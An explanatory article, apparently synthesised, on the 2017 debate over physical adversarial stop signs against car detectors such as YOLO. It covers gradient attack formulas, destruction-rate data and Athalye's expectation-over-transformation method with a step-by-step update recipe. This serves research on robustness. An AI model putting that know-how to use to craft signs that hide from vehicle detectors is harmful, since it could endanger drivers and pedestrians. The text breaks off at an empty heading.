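# The 2017 dispute over whether sign detectors in moving cars resist adversarial examples

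## Sign detectors and printed adversarial examples before July 2017

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong output. Most early examples were digital photographs with pixel changes too faint for a person to notice, which caused a model to mislabel images it had previously labeled correctly. Researchers then asked whether physical objects in front of a camera could cause the same errors. Stop signs became a common test case because a self-driving car that overlooks one could cause a fatal accident.

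In July 2017, four researchers at the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai et al., 2017) that the danger was small, because a moving camera views a sign from many distances and angles and an altered sign would mislead the car's model in only a few frames. Replies followed within days. By the end of the year, the Illinois group itself and a rival team had each printed stop signs that detectors missed. Much of the disagreement was about technical details, including how an attacker computes the pattern for the sign.

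### Three ways to compute a perturbation

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). They studied classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, and looked for the smallest alteration, or perturbation, that would change the label. They made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label photographs of quite different things "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Random noise has no comparable effect. On handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial perturbations about one-sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

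Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a cost function $J(X, y)$, which grows as the model's output for image $X$ departs from the label $y$. An attacker leaves the weights alone and calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the cost, to find which way to change that pixel. This requires full access to the model, so researchers call it a white-box attack.

The cheapest method is the fast sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

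$$X_{adv} = X + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(X, y_{true}))$$

The method uses one calculation to move every pixel value by the same amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss for the correct label. To explain why such a small change has such a large effect, Goodfellow and colleagues considered a model whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the perturbation shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image 300 pixels square holds 270,000 values, so each can change imperceptibly while the total shift is large. The same arithmetic suggests a weakness, because the contributions add up only while each change falls on its intended input, and a camera that resizes or displaces the pattern disturbs that match.

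The second method repeats the first in small steps. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, start from the original image and apply

$$X_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\{X_N + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(X_N, y_{true}))\}$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and the clipping keeps every pixel value within $\epsilon$ of its original. They used steps of 1 on the 0–255 scale, and 20 of them when $\epsilon$ was 16. Because the attacker recomputes the gradient after every step, the result fits the model more closely. A variant steers the image towards the label to which the model gives the lowest probability, so that a dog might come out as an aeroplane instead of as another breed of dog.

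The third method is the oldest, and takes its name from L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine. Szegedy and colleagues used it to search for a perturbation $r$ that minimises

$$c\,|r| + J(X + r, y_{fool})$$

while all pixel values stay in their valid range. The first term penalises large perturbations. The second falls as the model's output approaches a wrong label $y_{fool}$ that the attacker has chosen. The constant $c$ sets the balance between them, and the attacker has to search for it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which writes the first term as a squared distance, describes this as a line search for the value that yields the closest adversarial image. Lu and colleagues rank the methods in the order one would expect: L-BFGS generally succeeds more often than the others and with smaller changes, and the iterative method outperforms the fast one.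 That ranking holds for digital images.

In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the target model computes a perturbation on another model and tries it on the target. Szegedy and colleagues measured how often this works among six small digit classifiers. The second model misclassified from 2% to 87% of the perturbed images, depending on the pair.

### From classifiers to detectors

A classifier labels a picture that has already been cropped around an object. A car's camera captures the whole street, so the car needs a detector, a model that finds the objects in a full scene and gives each one a box, a label and a confidence score. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) explain in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* why detectors are harder to attack. The attacker has to control the scores of all the boxes that might capture the sign, wherever it appears in the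 scene and however large it is, rather than one set of label probabilities for an object near the centre at a nearly constant size.

YOLO, the detector at the centre of the 2017 dispute, processes the whole frame in one pass through a network. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) describes the original version, which resizes the image to 448 × 448 pixels and divides it into a grid of 7 × 7 cells. The cell that contains an object's centre is responsible for detecting it. Each cell predicts two boxes, each with a position, width, height and confidence. Training pushes the confidence towards zero where there is no object, and otherwise towards the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. This overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, so two boxes of the same size and shape, one shifted sideways by a third of its width,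 score 0.5.

Each cell also predicts a probability for every class of object, assuming an object is present. The program multiplies these probabilities by the box confidences and discards every box whose product falls below a threshold. If several remaining boxes overlap on one object, a final step called non-maximal suppression removes the duplicates. The network uses features from the entire image to predict each box, so a sign's surroundings can affect whether the detector reports it. Redmon and colleagues acknowledged that their model had trouble placing boxes on small objects.

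*YOLO9000* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016) introduced the second version, which takes a 416 × 416 image and uses a finer grid of 13 × 13 cells, each 32 pixels wide. Every cell predicts five boxes, making 845 in total, and each box now has its own class probabilities. Eykholt and colleagues ran the same design with 19 × 19 cells, which gives 1,805 boxes. A stop sign vanishes from the output only if every box's stop-sign score stays below the threshold.

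*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) detects objects in two stages. It first resizes the image so that the shorter side is 600 pixels, then passes it through a network that produces a map of features, with one position for every 16 pixels. At each position, a small additional network evaluates nine reference boxes, or anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, which makes about 20,000 anchors in a typical image. For each anchor, the small network estimates whether the box contains an object and how its edges should move to fit. Removing near-duplicates leaves about 2,000 proposals. The best 300 or so go on to the second stage, which assigns each one a class or labels it background. An attacker could in principle target either stage, by suppressing the proposals or by corrupting their labels.

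The extra stage slows detection. With its most accurate network, Faster R-CNN processed 5 frames a second, while the original YOLO processed 45. Faster R-CNN scored higher on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard test of detection accuracy, with 73.2% against YOLO's 63.4%.

### Printed images in front of a phone

Until 2016, work on adversarial examples for neural networks had assumed that the attacker could feed pixels straight into the model. Kurakin and colleagues tested whether the examples still worked after being printed and photographed. They used Inception v3, a classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. They printed pairs of clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a Nexus 5x phone and ran the classifier on the photographs. Each test used 102 images. They made no special effort to help the perturbations survive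 printing and photographing.

To measure survival they defined the destruction rate, the share of adversarial images that stop being adversarial after some transformation $T$, here printing and photographing. Let $C(X, y)$ equal 1 if the model gives image $X$ the label $y$ and 0 if it does not, and let $\overline{C}$ stand for $1 - C$. Then

$$d = \frac{\sum_k C(X^k, y^k)\;\overline{C}(X^k_{adv}, y^k)\;C(T(X^k_{adv}), y^k)}{\sum_k C(X^k, y^k)\;\overline{C}(X^k_{adv}, y^k)}$$

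The destruction rate is the share of successful attacks that fail after the transformation. An attack is successful if the model labels the clean image correctly and the perturbed image incorrectly, and it fails after the transformation if the model labels the image correctly again. If 50 digital attacks succeed and the model labels 10 of the printed versions correctly, the destruction rate is 20%. A high rate is good for the defender. However, an attack is counted as surviving even when the photograph is so poor that the model would also mislabel a clean print.

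With $\epsilon = 16$, the destruction rate was 12.5% for the fast method, 40.4% for the iterative method and 72.2% for the variant that aims at the least likely label. Weaker perturbations were destroyed more often, and at $\epsilon = 2$ the rate for the fast method was 61.1%. Printing thus reversed the digital ranking of the attacks. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods exploit subtler patterns, which the printer and camera are more likely to wipe out. This explanation fits their results when they kept only images that the model misread with high confidence in digital form. The destruction rate then fell to 5.1% for the fast method but rose to 60.0% for the iterative method.

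This was good evidence that adversarial examples can exist on paper, but weak evidence about roads. Kurakin and colleagues took their photographs indoors, with the camera "pointed approximately straight at the page". They neither controlled nor recorded the distance, though Lu and colleagues describe it as short, with a single photograph for each image. The processing mattered at least as much, because it largely removed any slant or change of scale before the classifier received the image. Codes printed in the corners of each sheet let a program straighten the photograph, crop each picture and restore it to its original size. The loss of detail and colour in the printer and the lens remained. A detector in a car has to work without this correction, because it is not given the positions of the sign's corners.

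### What the camera records on the approach

The size of a sign in the image follows from simple geometry:

$$\text{width in pixels} = \frac{\text{focal length in pixels} \times \text{sign width}}{\text{distance}}$$

*Auto-calibration Method Using Stop Signs for Urban Autonomous Driving Applications* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses the same relation to calibrate car cameras. The American manual of road signs, FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), requires a stop sign to be at least 30 inches (0.76 m) wide on ordinary single-lane roads. A focal length of 1,000 pixels is a reasonable round figure, since a camera with a 66° field of view and images 1,280 pixels wide has a focal length of about 985 pixels by the formula in *Integrated Design and Reproducible Feasibility Analysis of a Four-Wheel Rover* (2026).

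The table shows how such a sign appears in a 1,280 × 720 frame, assuming it stands 3 m to the side of the camera's path and faces straight down the road. The middle columns show the sign's size after each detector resizes the frame.

| Distance | Width in the frame | Width in YOLO's 416-pixel input | Width in Faster R-CNN's input | Offset from the frame's centre | Viewing angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
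| 100 m | 8 px | 2 px | 6 px | 30 px | 2° |
| 30 m | 25 px | 8 px | 21 px | 100 px | 6° |
| 10 m | 76 px | 25 px | 63 px | 300 px | 17° |

At 30 m the sign spans a quarter of one YOLO cell, and even at 10 m it is only half as wide as the smallest square anchor in Faster R-CNN. Both detectors can therefore miss an unaltered sign at a distance. But the distant frames matter most for safety, because a car needs room to stop. In braking tests by Han and colleagues, a car travelling downhill at 25 miles an hour needed 27.7 m for an emergency stop. At that distance the sign is about 27 pixels wide in the full frame.

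The sign also drifts outwards in the frame as the car approaches, moving three columns from the central column of YOLO's grid. Its vertical position changes by the same rule, as *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains, and a slope or a pitching car shifts it further. Blur varies too. The test images in *Detection of the Group of Traffic Signs with Central Slice Theorem* (2019) were 20 pixels square, equivalent to a distance of about 25 m, and some were hard to identify by eye. Slowing for the sign reduces motion blur, but mostly in the later frames.

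Lighting also changes with shadow, weather and the camera's exposure, but this is probably the lesser obstacle for an attacker. When Kurakin and colleagues altered digital images, changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the adversarial examples made by the fast and iterative methods. Blur, noise and image compression destroyed far more, up to 80–90% of those made by the iterative methods.

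Distance affects a printed pattern much as blur does. If an attacker prints a perturbation in 1 cm squares, and each square fills roughly one pixel at 10 m, then each pixel averages about nine squares at 30 m and about a hundred at 100 m. The light and dark squares then largely cancel out. Broad patches would keep more contrast at the same distance.

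## July 2017: the case that a moving camera defeats adversarial signs

Jiajun Lu, Hussein Sibai, Evan Fabry and David Forsyth posted their paper on 12 July 2017. They accepted that adversarial examples could survive printing, but objected that earlier experiments ignored the camera's movement, which changes the viewing distance and angle.

### The argument

Because the camera's resolution is fixed, the same printed pattern reaches the detector at a different size in every frame as the car moves. Lu and colleagues argued that the pattern works only within a small range of sizes, and therefore only within a narrow band of distances. The car soon leaves that band, and in the frames before and after it, the sign appears at sizes where the detector works normally.

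Lu and colleagues then proposed using those other frames in a method they called rolling majority voting. The control system would store the detector's results for the last several frames and act on the most common one. With a window of five frames, two misreadings still leave three correct readings, and the car stops. They expected attacks to be weaker at a distance, so the window should start to fill with correct readings once the sign was near enough for the detector to find it. By the time the car reached the dangerous distances, most of the readings in the window would already be correct.

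The vote helps only if the band is short compared with the whole approach. If a pattern worked from 30 m down to 5 m, most frames would be wrong, so the vote would be wrong too. Elsewhere in the paper, Lu and colleagues distinguish adversarial effects from ordinary mistakes using their finding that detector errors are "quite random while adversarial effects are quite consistent". Voting removes random errors well because they seldom dominate several frames in a row, but a consistent error survives the vote until a change of distance or angle ends it.

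### Why a fine pattern disappears with distance

A camera can record a repeating pattern only if each repeat covers at least two pixels, one for the light part and one for the dark. Take a focal length of 1,000 pixels, as in the earlier table, and a sign covered in light and dark stripes that repeat every 2 cm. At a distance of $d$ metres, the width of one repeat in pixels is

$$\frac{1000 \times 0.02}{d} = \frac{20}{d}$$

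That gives four pixels at 5 m and two at 10 m, which is the limit. At 10 m, the camera records alternating light and dark if the stripes happen to line up with the pixels, but an even grey if they sit half a pixel to one side, because every pixel then takes in half of a light stripe and half of a dark one.

Beyond 10 m the camera can no longer resolve the stripes. Some contrast remains for a few more metres, but it appears as false, broader stripes that the attacker did not design. If the stripes shade smoothly into one another, averaging within each pixel leaves at most 90% of the contrast at 5 m, 64% at 10 m and 30% at 15 m. At 20 m each pixel covers one full repeat of the pattern, so only grey remains.

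The detector then shrinks the frame, which reduces the greatest distance at which one repeat still covers two pixels. The table shows this distance for a 1,280 × 720 frame and for the resized versions that each detector processes.

| Width of one repeat | Camera frame | Faster R-CNN's input | YOLO's 416-pixel input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 2.5 m | 2.1 m | 0.8 m |
| 2 cm | 10 m | 8.3 m | 3.3 m |
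| 10 cm | 50 m | 42 m | 16 m |
| 20 cm | 100 m | 83 m | 33 m |

Han and colleagues' car needed 27.7 m for an emergency stop. For a pattern on a sign to reach YOLO from that distance, each repeat must be at least about 17 cm wide, so a 30-inch sign has room for only four and a half repeats. Fine noise therefore cannot affect this detector at that range, whichever method produced it. Broad patches could, if such a coarse pattern can still mislead the network.

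Later experiments also found that adversarial patches weaken with distance, though less neatly than the arithmetic suggests. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) studied patches that hide people from the second version of YOLO. When such a patch shrinks in the image, neighbouring colours mix and fine detail is lost. To counter this, they grouped the patch's pixels into clusters of uniform colour during optimisation. They displayed the patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures and filmed them from 2 m to 9 m. Every optimised patch tended to become less effective with distance, but the clustered patches outperformed an ordinary one at most distances.

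However, the fading was erratic, with large jumps at particular distances for some of the figures. Coarser patches, with fewer than about 1,000 clusters, had little effect in digital tests. That threshold comes from one attack on person detectors and may not apply to stop signs, but it suggests that an attacker cannot make a pattern arbitrarily coarse and still have it work.

The width of the band also depends on the detector. In tests on rendered traffic signs, *AdvScene* (2026) found that zooming out left fewer pixels on the patch and made the attack less successful. Zooming in made it more successful, until the effect levelled off or the sign's surroundings no longer fit in the image. Two recent detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, reacted differently to the same changes of view, even when the attack had worked about equally well on both from the starting position.

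### Why a slight change of size can be enough

A pattern that works only within a narrow band of distances must fail both farther away and closer up. Loss of detail explains the failure farther away. Closer up, the camera records more detail, but the pattern fails because it is misaligned. Any change in its size, larger or smaller, moves the perturbation's small contributions onto the wrong inputs.

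Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, had studied this effect two years before the Illinois paper. They applied three image classifiers to a selected region around the object instead of the whole picture, which changed the object's size and position in the network's input. Write $T$ for this change, $X$ for the clean image and $r$ for the perturbation. Close to an image that the network recognises, they found, its score $f$ for the correct label behaves roughly like a sum:

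$$f(T(X + r)) \approx f(T(X)) + w \cdot T(r)$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights of the linear model that the network resembles in that neighbourhood. The first term hardly changes, because the training photographs show objects at many sizes and positions. The second term shrinks, because the attacker fitted $r$ to the weights at one size and position, and training does not make the network respond to $r$ at any other. Accuracy returned almost to its level on unperturbed images. This held even when the attacker allowed for one such change of region, because the defender could choose a different one.

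This supports an important part of the Illinois argument because it explains how a detector can still recognise a stop sign at a new size while the adversarial pattern printed on it stops working.

Two later measurements indicate how small a change can defeat an adversarial image. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, reported that a zoom of 1.002 was enough to restore the correct label of an ordinary adversarial picture of a cat. In an image 300 pixels wide, that zoom moves the edges by about a third of a pixel and erases almost no detail. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, tested patches meant to confuse Faster R-CNN in aerial pictures. Shrinking either the patch or the picture to 89.5% of its size eliminated the effect in their digital example.

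If a pattern on a stop sign were as sensitive as that patch and worked at 10 m, it would have no effect at 11.2 m. A car travelling at 25 miles an hour covers that 1.2 m in about a tenth of a second. Lu and colleagues had this kind of narrow range in mind.

Hartnett and colleagues also tested their patches outdoors, fixing a printed patch four feet square to the roof of a Jeep and filming it from a drone in the Californian desert. In 22 video sequences they found no frame in which a patch worked as intended, although close-up phone photographs of the prints did produce false detections. They suspected scale was the main cause but noted that this was hard to test directly. Each pixel of the satellite images used for one patch covered 30 cm of ground, so the 160-pixel patch corresponded to a square 48 m across, about 40 times the width of the print. That mismatch is far greater than any on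 a road, where a stop sign triples in apparent size as a car approaches from 30 m to 10 m.

### Prints on A4 paper

Lu and colleagues' main experiment used 180 photographs of stop signs. They computed perturbations with the fast method, the iterative method and L-BFGS, first against YOLO and then against a classifier. They printed signs on A4 paper, photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, and ran YOLO on the photographs. For each attack they calculated the destruction rate, which here means the share of perturbed signs that YOLO detected again.

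The experiments used much stronger perturbations than usual. Weaker ones worked even less well when printed, although the paper does not report those figures. Using stronger perturbations makes the rates hard to compare with earlier work, but it favours the attacker, so a failure of the attacks is stronger evidence against them.

| Attack | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
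| Fast, computed on YOLO | 78% | 82% |
| Iterative, computed on YOLO | 32% | 86% |
| L-BFGS, computed on YOLO | 51% | 93% |
| Fast, computed on a classifier | 70% | 22% |
| Iterative, computed on a classifier | 60% | 67% |
| L-BFGS, computed on a classifier | 90% | 100% |

The iterative attack on YOLO shows the predicted effect most clearly. YOLO missed about two-thirds of the perturbed signs from half a metre away, but only one in seven from 1.5 metres. The L-BFGS attack weakened nearly as much with distance, while the fast method was weak at both distances.

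The fast attack computed on a classifier was the one exception to the trend. Its destruction rate was 70% at 0.5 m and only 22% at 1.5 m, so it worked better from further away. Its patterns were coarse enough to keep their contrast at a distance, but up close they may have been too large in the image to have their full effect.

This exception is important even though it is only one row. Lu and colleagues expected the vote to start with correct readings because attacks weaken with distance. If an attacker can choose a pattern that works best from far away, the first readings in the window may be wrong, when the car most needs to start braking.

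### How much the A4 figures can support

YOLO often missed the unaltered prints, detecting 65% of them at 0.5 m and 28% at 1.5 m. In one set of photographs that Lu and colleagues reproduced, it detected the clean sign and all the perturbed versions at 0.5 m, but none of them at 1.5 m. They acknowledged that small signs are hard for YOLO to detect, adversarial or not.

A different detector might have given different results. In October, the same four authors reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) that YOLO failed considerably earlier than Faster R-CNN as signs shrank in the image.

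These clean detection rates are also a problem for the proposed vote. If frames were independent, a majority vote over five frames would detect an unaltered sign about 76% of the time when the detection rate per frame was 65%, and about 14% of the time when it was 28%.

The percentages also suggest how many signs the rates are based on. All the rates for attacks on YOLO match whole numbers of signs out of 65 at 0.5 m and out of 28 at 1.5 m. The iterative attack's 32% and 86%, for example, are 21 of 65 and 24 of 28. The rates for attacks on the classifier match whole numbers out of 20 and 9. These totals are inferred from rounded percentages, so other totals are possible. But YOLO also detected 65% and 28% of the clean prints, which would make sense if there were about 100 signs and the authors counted, at each distance, only those whose clean print YOLO detected.

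Such a rule would be sensible because it avoids crediting an attack with hiding a sign that the detector would have missed anyway, a weakness of Kurakin and colleagues' original measure. However, it means that the table's two columns describe different sets of signs. The 28 signs that YOLO could find at 1.5 m were presumably the ones it recognised most easily, and therefore the hardest to hide at any distance.

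To see how large this effect could be, suppose the 28 signs were among the 65 and included all 21 that YOLO recovered from the iterative attack at 0.5 m. The destruction rate for those 28 signs would then have risen only from 75% to 86%. For L-BFGS, where YOLO recovered 33 of 65 at the shorter distance, the rise could disappear altogether. These are extreme cases, and the physics of the camera makes a real effect of distance likely. But comparing only signs that YOLO could detect at both distances would have given much stronger evidence.

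The coarse-pattern exception has even less evidence behind it. By the same reconstruction, it compares 14 of 20 signs at the shorter distance with 2 of 9 at the longer one, where a single sign changes the rate by 11 percentage points. The experiment also tested these prints on YOLO, although the attacker had used a classifier to calculate the attack. That half of the table therefore tests whether the attack transfers from the classifier to YOLO, and does not show how distance affects an attack on the classifier itself.

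The test distances were also short. FHWA's *2009 Edition Chapter 2B. Regulatory Signs, Barricades, and Gates* (2009), the American rule in force at the time, set the width of a stop sign at 30 inches on single-lane roads and 36 inches on multi-lane roads. If the printed sign filled the 21 cm width of an A4 sheet, a 30-inch sign would look the same size from 3.6 times as far away. The test distances would then correspond to about 1.8 m and 5.4 m for a 30-inch sign, and 2.2 m and 6.5 m for a 36-inch sign.

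With the camera assumed earlier and a sign 3 m to the side, the sign leaves the frame when the car is about 4.7 m away, so the car would never film it from 1.8 m. This helps Lu and colleagues' case in one way, because most of their attacks worked best at that distance, which hardly matters on the road. But the other distance they tested falls just before the sign leaves the frame, and the experiment produced no measurements equivalent to 10 m, 20 m or 30 m from a real sign.

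Small prints have remained a problem in this kind of work. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes attacks on traffic-sign classifiers, including versions printed on A4 paper, with sample photographs taken from 0.5 m. The attack succeeded close to 80% of the time with full access to the model. Success fell with distance, which the paper attributes partly to the small size of the prints.

### The road test

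For the road test, Lu and colleagues fixed a Logitech C922 Pro webcam to the windscreen of a Lincoln MK-Z and connected it to a computer in the car running darkflow, an implementation of YOLO. They printed two stop signs, each in one clean and three adversarial versions, on two 34-by-44-inch posters. Two more posters carried another sign and its adversarial versions. They cut out the printed signs, attached them one at a time to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times, recording two frames a second.

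YOLO detected the real sign from farther away than any of the prints, clean or perturbed. Lu and colleagues expected this because the prints were smaller, blurrier and less reflective. YOLO detected the perturbed prints much like the clean ones. The only notable exception was a perturbed print that it labelled a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others. Lu and colleagues thought the most likely causes were low resolution and ordinary detector error, rather than the perturbation.

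The result fits their argument, but it also fits a simpler explanation they gave themselves, that the camera never came close enough to pick up the perturbation. The eight signs shared two posters, so if each poster was divided into equal quarters, each sign was at most 17 inches wide. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign that wide would cover 43 pixels of the frame at 10 m and 14 pixels of YOLO's input, less than half of one grid cell. Little of a fine pattern would reach the detector at that size.

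Testing the narrow band would require a printed sign that reliably fooled the detector from one position on the road, so that driving through that position would show how quickly the effect ended. Lu and colleagues had no such sign. Their drives showed that these particular prints were harmless from a car, but not whether movement or low resolution was responsible.

The low frame rate adds to the uncertainty. At 25 miles an hour, a car travels 5.6 m in the half second between frames, so it would record only four or five frames from 30 m away until the sign leaves the picture. A failure confined to one or two metres could easily fall between frames. A vote would also have few frames to count, and two wrong ones in a row would be close to a majority. The car may well have been going more slowly and recorded more frames. In any case, Lu and colleagues judged the recordings frame by frame and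 did not run the vote they proposed.

### The evidence on angle

There was much less evidence for the claim about viewing angle. In the laboratory, Lu and colleagues printed a poster showing one stop sign and a version of it perturbed by the fast method. YOLO generally detected both from distances between 20 cm and 2 m. But from one camera angle at about 20 cm, it repeatedly misclassified the perturbed sign as a toilet while still detecting the clean one. The error lasts two frames in the published sequence.

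They concluded that a perturbation may work only from a particular angle as well as a particular distance, and that a passing car would soon leave that angle. They also called the experiment simple and said they wanted to design a comprehensive test. The experiment used a single pattern and a distance at which no car would film a sign.

Angle probably matters less than distance for most of the approach. Turning a flat sign away from the camera by an angle $\theta$ multiplies its apparent width by $\cos\theta$. If the sign is 3 m to the side, this narrows it by 0.5% at 30 m and by 4% at 10 m, while its overall size triples between those distances. The narrowing becomes large only in the last few metres, reaching 14% at 5 m. A 4% change could still disable a pattern as delicate as Athalye's cat picture, but if an attacker's pattern already worked despite the change in size, angle would add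 little difficulty until the car was very near.

In December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry described their explanation more tentatively. They wrote in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that their July paper had "speculated" that changes of scale, rotation and orientation disrupted the patterns. They stood by their observation that existing adversarial signs, filmed on video, did not seem to affect the detector much.

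### Attacks designed for one view

The most serious limitation was the choice of attacks. All three methods compute a perturbation for a single digital image at a single size, and none of the attacks in the experiments accounted for other distances or angles. The results therefore measured the fragility of patterns that nobody had tried to make robust. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues had already called their own success with printed images a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve by modelling the camera when computing the perturbation, and they expected future attacks to do so.

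Lu and colleagues also handicapped their attack on YOLO by pushing the detector's entire output towards zero, including the positions of the boxes and the probabilities of every class. For example, with 845 boxes and the 80 everyday classes of COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the second version of YOLO outputs four coordinates, one confidence score and 80 class probabilities for each box. Only 845 of these 71,825 numbers are stop-sign probabilities. Lowering those, or the confidence scores of the boxes on the sign, would be enough to hide the sign.

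Most of the other numbers don't affect whether the detector reports a stop sign, but the attack used part of its limited perturbation to change them. The perturbations were unusually strong, but Lu and colleagues wrote that the method was "not an ideal method of attack" and might have made their examples easier to detect. They planned to target only the stop-sign confidence in later work.

The paper's conclusions were narrower than its title. They covered existing methods applied to stop signs in Lu and colleagues' own dataset, and described the work on real driving as preliminary. Lu and colleagues ended by asking whether anyone could build a pattern that keeps fooling a model from most distances and angles. They expected such examples to reveal a good deal about how deep networks represent patterns, but if none could be built, adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with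 little practical impact".

The first half of that reasoning follows from how a detector learns. Training teaches it to recognise a stop sign at many sizes, so it must contain features that respond to the sign's shape and lettering across those sizes. A perturbation that works at only one size may exploit only how the sign happens to fall on the pixel grid, but one that works at every distance would have to act on similarly stable features, and studying it could help identify them.

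Ian Goodfellow, who had devised the fast method, read the same results differently. He said in Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world* that the adversarial examples "do clearly interfere" with the detector. The A4 figures support him at close range. By the reconstruction above, the iterative attack hid 44 of the 65 signs that YOLO could otherwise find at half a metre. Forsyth told Quartz that the correct conclusion was "more research is needed".

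Nicolas Papernot of Pennsylvania State University agreed with Goodfellow and added that a more sophisticated attacker would probably design a pattern to work from different angles. On 17 July, five days after the Illinois paper appeared, Athalye published images optimised for many sizes and rotations.

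## July 2017: images optimised to survive zoom and rotation

Athalye wrote the reply for OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, to answer "a claim from last week" that self-driving cars would be hard to trick because their cameras capture objects at many scales and angles. Athalye first confirmed the observation behind that claim. An ordinary attack had altered a picture of a tabby cat so that Inception v3, the classifier from Kurakin and colleagues' printing tests, labelled it a desktop computer, but the picture regained its correct label at a zoom of 1.002.

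But the ordinary attack had computed its perturbation for only one view, so Athalye computed a new one against a large collection of copies of the classifier, each of which randomly rescaled the picture before labelling it. The resulting picture stayed adversarial at every size in the chosen range, even when the attack could change only the pixels of the cat. That restriction is realistic, since someone who tampers with a stop sign can print on the sign but not on the sky behind it. Athalye then added random rotations, shifts, noise and changes of brightness, and produced a picture that survived those too. The tests used freshly drawn transformations, so the success did not depend on a fixed list of views.

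### Optimising for the average view

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) describes the method, called expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, posted the first version on 24 July. Athalye wrote the later versions with three other members of LabSix, a research group with ties to MIT.

An ordinary attack looks for a picture $x'$, close to the original $x$, that maximises the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to a wrong label $y$. EOT adds a distribution $T$ of transformations. Each transformation $t$ turns the attacker's picture into something the classifier might actually receive, for instance a smaller, tilted and noisier copy. The attacker then solves

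$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y \mid t(x'))\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[d(t(x'), t(x))\right] < \epsilon$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}$ is the average over views drawn from $T$, and $d$ measures how different the altered and original pictures look after the same transformation.

The logarithm makes the attack concentrate on the views where it is still failing. Raising the wrong label's probability from 90% to 99% in one view adds about 0.1 to that view's score, while raising it from 0.1% to 10% adds 4.6. This helps against a majority vote across frames, where narrowly fooling the classifier in most frames is more useful than fooling it with high confidence in a few.

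Nobody can average over every possible view, but the attack needs only an estimate. The probability of drawing a given view does not depend on the picture, so the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, and a few random views $t_1, \dots, t_K$ approximate it:

$$\nabla_{x'}\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y \mid t(x'))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\nabla_{x'} \log P(y \mid t(x'))\right] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_{x'} \log P(y \mid t_k(x'))$$

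An estimate from ten views is noisy, but it is correct on average, and the errors largely cancel over hundreds of updates.

The attacker still has to convert a gradient for the transformed view into changes to the original picture. Each pixel of a zoomed, rotated or shifted view is a weighted sum of the picture's pixels, so $t(x') = Ax' + b$, where $A$ holds the weights. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to the view, the chain rule gives $A^{\top} g$ as the gradient with respect to the picture.

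If one view shrinks the picture to a third of its width, each pixel of that view averages a block of nine picture pixels, and $A^{\top}$ gives each of the nine an equal share of the gradient. The gradient from a small view therefore changes whole blocks together, and only larger views contribute finer detail. Including small views in $T$ should steer the optimisation towards broad patches that a camera can still resolve at a distance.

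### One update, step by step

Athalye, in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, a tutorial from the same month, worked through a simple case in code. The aim was to make Inception v3 label a cat "guacamole" at any tilt up to 45° in either direction. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw ten random angles between −45° and 45° and rotate the current picture by each.
2. Run the classifier on all ten copies and average the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of "guacamole".
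3. Compute the gradient of this average with respect to the unrotated picture, and move every pixel value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Clip every value to within 8/255 of its original, and to the valid range from 0 to 1.

The ordinary attack uses the unrotated picture in place of the ten copies. Athalye ran it for 100 updates with a limit of 2/255. The classifier labelled the resulting image guacamole, but no longer did so when the image was rotated by 22.5°. The robust attack ran for 300 updates, and at the last update the average loss over ten random angles was 0.0023, equivalent to a probability of about 99.8% for guacamole.

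The robust attack used 3,000 gradient calculations, compared with 100 for the ordinary one, and allowed changes four times as large. The extra computation was clearly no obstacle. Athalye chose these settings for a demonstration, so they do not show the smallest perturbation that would have worked.

### Why the sizes change at every update

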